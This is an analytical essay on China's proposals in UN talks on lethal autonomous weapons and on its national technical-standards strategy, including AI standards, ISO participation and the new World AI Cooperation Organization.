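China suggested a treaty, again modelled on the blinding-laser protocol, against weapons with all five traits. It is hard to imagine an army that would want such a weapon. A drone that recognised a leader's face and killed him without human approval would be exempt because it does not kill indiscriminately, and an off switch would also be enough to exempt it. An ordinary missile that nobody can recall after launch would be neither banned nor acceptable, since it need not be indiscriminate but nobody can suspend it. Each country would choose its own safeguards for acceptable weapons.

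China's reasoning is close to Pardhi's argument about dual-use technology. China argued that because autonomy can serve many purposes, general prohibitions might undermine legitimate defence and even peaceful uses. Pardhi had warned that the caveats in China's proposal might make it meaningless, and the working paper supports her warning better than anything else China has published on the subject. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum also criticises the narrow threshold, which he says leaves out many systems that China is developing.

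China had already listed the five traits in the April 2018 paper, which Pardhi cites, and Mako found the same threshold in China's contributions through 2025. The definition stayed the same in those years while the PLA's use of AI advanced. This counts somewhat against fear as the main motive and in favour of a wish to look responsible without restricting China's own options. The evidence is imperfect because American AI was improving too, and Beijing may have felt no closer to catching up.

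In April 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated most of the 2021 themes in a submission to the United Nations, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). It again asked for human control of weapons, but omitted the demands for suspension at any time and for limits on the military use of AI data. Pardhi's objection applied most strongly to the data limits, although the ministry gave no reason for omitting them. The ministry also replaced "start a war" with "launching an invasion", which is even less like no first use.

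China still says it supports a binding treaty once "the conditions are mature", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. In November 2025, according to Mako, 156 states backed a UN resolution urging progress towards rules on autonomous weapons. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against it. China's new disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that the military use of AI was an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

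Pardhi's claim that China had "taken the lead in shaping the discussion" now looks overstated. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) credits the Netherlands, which chairs the CCW's expert group, with leading work on the draft text since 2024. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the formal proposal to open treaty negotiations, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Many governments now favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others, as China does, but some of them would ban far more than China would.

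Pardhi was right that the talks would be slow. The next review conference opened on 16 November 2026, almost five years after China submitted its paper. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules. But the CCW works by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how those two countries weakened the text until, early on the last morning, "negotiate" became "elaborate" and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. A few countries dictated the outcome, as Pardhi had predicted, but they did so by preventing rules. Løvold does not name China among the blockers, but this is weak evidence of its role because the final bargaining took place behind closed doors.

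On 19 November, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing, Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention military decisions and includes only a general remark by Xi that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". China had already asked for human control of weapons in 2021, so the agreement was not a new concession on its part. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

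Bessent's description was ambiguous. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke of involving humans in "any military decisions", but also of barring AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". The first could require a person to approve every strike, while the second could let a general order an attack and leave the drones to choose their targets. China's 2022 definition of an acceptable weapon also seems to allow this, as long as the drones obey the laws of war and someone can call them off.

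## Technical standards and the links between state and industry

China also wants more influence over the technical rules for ordinary products. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together or meet a set quality, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the way a phone connects to a network. Pardhi and Gargeyas examined China's plans for such standards in two pieces from January 2022.

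### Why standards are valuable

A mobile phone works only if it follows the same standard as the network, and the standard may require a method that one company has patented. Every other manufacturer then needs a licence from that company. Chinese telecoms firms paid large sums for patents belonging to American companies such as Qualcomm and Cisco, as Gargeyas explained in *China's 'Standards 2035' Project Could Result in a Technological Cold War* (The Diplomat, 2021). Huawei now earns licence fees from its own 5G patents.

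The company behind a standard also gets a head start, since its products already comply and its competitors may have to redesign theirs. Its government can gain influence too, because a country that has built its network to one specification will find it expensive to switch.

### The 2021 outline

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the National Standardisation Development Outline in October 2021. In their Takshashila paper, Pardhi and Gargeyas explain that it consolidates the goals of China Standards 2035, an earlier project on the future of the country's standards. They chart its tasks in seven fields, including technological innovation, industry, green development and opening up to the outside world.

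The *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021), translated by CSET, sets targets for 2025. China would take less than 18 months on average to write a national standard, convert more than 85% of international standards into Chinese ones, and set up more than 50 "innovation bases" for standards. The government and the market would also contribute equally to new standards. By 2035, the system would be "market-driven and government-guided", with companies as its "mainstay".

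Pardhi and Gargeyas write that the Chinese government expects technical standards to promote innovation and raise the quality of industry, and sees a chance to gain influence abroad and a larger role in international organisations. In an article in The Diplomat, they add a commercial reason. China's exports had halved as a share of its economy over the previous decade, and licences and royalties could bring its manufacturers more income. Standards that match foreign ones would also make it easier to trade commodities in bulk and win contracts overseas.

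In the same article, they list AI, quantum computing and biotechnology as fields in which China wants to use standards to strengthen research. They expect technical skill to give Chinese companies more influence over standards, which would let China dictate the terms of innovation in some technologies. The second effect is less plausible than the first, because a standard that China writes for itself binds foreign companies only if they want to sell there. Beijing also needs other countries or an international body to adopt it.

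### Who writes the standards

China has five levels of standards. The figures below are for early 2026 and come from SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026). The European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and three European standards bodies fund the SESEC project to monitor Chinese standards.

| Level | Who issues them | Number |
|---|---|---|
| National | The Standardization Administration of China, with ministries writing the mandatory ones | over 50,000, including over 2,500 mandatory |
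| Sector | Ministries | over 150,000, together with local standards |
| Local | Provinces and cities | see above |
| Association | Industry associations and similar groups | over 122,000 |
| Enterprise | Individual companies | no figure |

The party and the State Council set the goals, and the Standardization Administration approves national projects. Companies can contribute through technical committees and associations. Pardhi and Gargeyas's chapter on the drivers of the policy also cites a 2020 party document on "united front work" in the private economy, meaning its efforts to guide business people outside the party.

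Gargeyas, writing alone in *China's '2035 Standards' quest to dominate global standard-setting* (Hinrich Foundation, 2023), argued that standard-setting looks collaborative but the state makes the final decision, and that almost all firms comply even with voluntary standards. Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson, in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* (Carnegie Endowment, 2021), took the promise of a larger role for companies more seriously. No government has enough experts to write all the standards a modern economy needs, so Beijing has to rely on companies. But they thought this would strengthen the state-led system rather than replace it. The two accounts are compatible, since companies can supply the knowledge while officials make the final decisions.

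According to SESEC, China had met most of the outline's targets for 2025 by April 2026, because officials were working to performance indicators. But SESEC found limited progress towards company-led standards, and noted that the government dominated even some association standards. More than half of 1,533 surveyed "Little Giants" (leading small firms in specialised fields) had never helped to write a national standard.

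Large companies are more involved in AI standards. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud help lead a project to grade how well businesses use AI. The industry ministry's AI standards committee had 41 members when it began in December 2024, including representatives of Baidu and Peking University, according to ORCA's *Shaping Next Generation Technology*. A year later, more than 800 organisations had joined its work.

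### Three obstacles and a more alarmed view

Pardhi and Gargeyas call the outline's goals "lofty" and name three obstacles: interoperability, over-standardisation and geopolitical pushback.

Interoperability is the ability of different products to work together. If a Chinese standard differs from the one used elsewhere, a manufacturer may have to make two versions of its product, and a country that buys Chinese equipment may have trouble connecting it to other equipment. Sheehan and colleagues recall that in the 1990s and early 2000s China deliberately created such differences to keep out foreign technology.

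Over-standardisation can mean too many rules or rules that come too early. Overlapping standards cost companies money and may contradict each other. An early standard can tie an industry to a technology that is soon out of date. Sheehan and colleagues worried most about early standards, because Beijing uses demanding standards to force manufacturers to modernise, whereas most countries use standards mainly to make products compatible.

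Pushback happens when foreign governments or companies resist a proposal because they distrust its sponsor. They have some grounds for distrust. Sheehan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese participants in international bodies had to vote for Huawei's proposals. In their Diplomat article, Pardhi and Gargeyas write that people get leading posts in these bodies "solely based on their experience and qualifications". This may be true of appointments, but it doesn't show that appointees are free to vote as they like.

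If China brings its standards into line with international ones, its products will work in more places, but Sheehan and colleagues expected this to make other countries suspect that China was trying to impose its own standards on the world. Sheehan and colleagues still thought that much of the strategy needed no response, and that foreign governments with evidence of abuse should press for tighter voting rules and help their own companies take part, rather than try to exclude Chinese engineers.

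Gargeyas was more alarmed in his 2021 article, published a month before the outline. He expected China to build its own technological bloc by offering cheap, easily adopted standards to developing countries where it had invested. Pardhi did not co-write that article, and its forecast differs from the joint paper on whether incompatible standards help China. The joint paper treats them as a disadvantage, which they are if Beijing wants to sell everywhere, but they would help it maintain a separate bloc by making it harder for members to leave.

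### AI standards since 2024

In June 2024, China's industry ministry and three other government bodies set targets for AI standards. According to CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), China was to write more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and help write at least 20 international ones.

China has very likely reached the first target. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) put the national programme at 344 AI standards by December 2025, up from 280 in July, but these were plans and not all were finished. The figures for the industry ministry's committee are a better guide. According to SESEC, 52 of its standards were pending ministry approval at the end of 2025 and another 22 were awaiting final approval. If about 50 of those 74 were published in 2026, that committee would have met the national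 target on its own.

Some of the most prominent new documents are only guidance. In May 2026 three ministries and agencies released one for grading the intelligence of AI devices, according to CGTN's *China unveils new national standards for AI terminal intelligence grading* (2026). It has parts for phones, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones, according to SESEC. Officials could use the grades to decide which devices count towards the AI Plus targets. China also published seven documents in 2026 on how AI agents identify, find and communicate with each other, according to the newsletter of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). Experts involved in both sets of documents told SESEC that these could later become voluntary or even mandatory standards.

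Few of these documents are likely to earn royalties the way 5G does, because a company can rarely charge others for using a definition or a test. Chinese experts have led the writing of six published international AI standards and are leading five more, on subjects such as data quality, the controllability of AI systems and how to measure a classifier's performance. China can still benefit from this work, because whoever designs a test helps decide which products do well on it. The agent documents come closest to the mobile phone example, because agents that follow different protocols may be unable to work together.

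China is also more active in international bodies generally. SESEC reports that it takes part in 99% of the technical work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has more experts there than any other country, and runs 104 committee secretariats, the fourth-highest number. But the United States has held senior ISO positions eight times as often as China, Germany six times and Japan five.

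China now adopts over 94% of international standards, well above the target of 85%. This seems to be evidence against the feared formation of separate blocs, although Sheehan and colleagues had warned that officials could easily manipulate such a figure by choosing what counts as "international" and "aligned".

China's AI standards are a reason to take that warning seriously. Its 2025 standard on AI risk management draws on an ISO document but has its own method of assessing and grading risks. Drafters from Alibaba Cloud are taking a similar approach to generative AI. They are contributing to an international specification, whose development China leads, and want to use its framework for a Chinese standard. But they told colleagues at a meeting that the specification's technical details were unlikely to suit China and that they would change them substantially. Many of the Chinese experts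 there wanted to publish the Chinese standard first.

Interoperability has therefore become a mild problem. Having two ways of assessing risk does not stop machines from working together, but a company that sells in China and abroad may have to do the paperwork twice. A "closed-loop AI ecosystem", in which chips, models and tests are all Chinese, could cause a more serious split. Yang Lei, an official at the institute that runs the national AI standards committee, used that term and described the transition as already under way.

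### Too many standards

Over-standardisation is the obstacle with the clearest evidence, much of it from Chinese experts. SESEC cites Li Aixian, a former vice president of the China National Institute of Standardization, who counted more than 400 association standards for drone technology. Two different standards limit the fuel consumption of commercial trucks, and smart televisions are subject to a national interface standard as well as separate ones from broadcasting, finance, electronics and communications. Some local standards for connected vehicles set conditions for entering the local market, which undermines the single national market that standards are supposed to support.

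Reforms to standards were already under way when Premier Li Qiang led a State Council study session on the subject in October 2025. Since March 2025, the authorities have stripped counties of the power to issue local standards and abolished nearly 2,000 unused "zombie standards". About 5,000 organisations may lose the right to issue association standards. The government has also ended several schemes that rewarded companies for their work on standards. Sheehan and colleagues foresaw in 2021 that prizes and subsidies would produce a burst of activity.

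Their greater worry, that China would standardise technologies too early, has less evidence behind it so far. Chinese officials complain that standards for AI and other new fields arrive too late. Guidance documents may also reduce the danger, because they are easier to abandon than mandatory standards. The committee's experts consider AI chip technology immature and are writing guidance on it.

The duplication also affects AI, however. The national AI committee reports to the Standardization Administration, while the industry ministry's committee does much of the same work. SESEC expects the two may compete and describes a wider "power battle" between the ministries and the standards agency. Companies are supposed to become the mainstay of this system, but the overlap may make it unclear which committee they should join.

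### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Official American policy is to push back against China's standards. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's AI plan, which aims to counter "Chinese influence in international governance bodies". But Basu also describes cuts to American cyber diplomacy and withdrawals from several international groups, which leave China more room. China's large presence in ISO suggests that foreign suspicion has not kept it out.

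China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa among the members, but not the United States, Japan or any EU country. In November China became the first member to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

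The membership somewhat resembles the bloc Gargeyas predicted. Xi Jinping has said he hopes the organisation will promote cooperation on technological standards, according to Fudan University, and RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising standards among its main functions. SESEC describes the organisation's priorities more modestly, as training and other help for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the United Nations. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

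Chinese AI models may do more than the organisation to spread Chinese practices. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the popularity of China's cheap, downloadable models gives its diplomacy more weight. But using a Chinese model does not commit a government to Chinese rules. In May 2026 Basu noted that developing countries used Chinese AI selectively and had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions. The signatures in July made his second point out of date, but a closed bloc is still unlikely because, as he argued more broadly, these countries want to deal with China, Europe and the United States at once.

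India was not among the 37 members in SESEC's list. In 2021, Gargeyas had called India a "novice" in setting technology standards, despite its technical skill, and urged it to invest in the technologies that would give it more influence.
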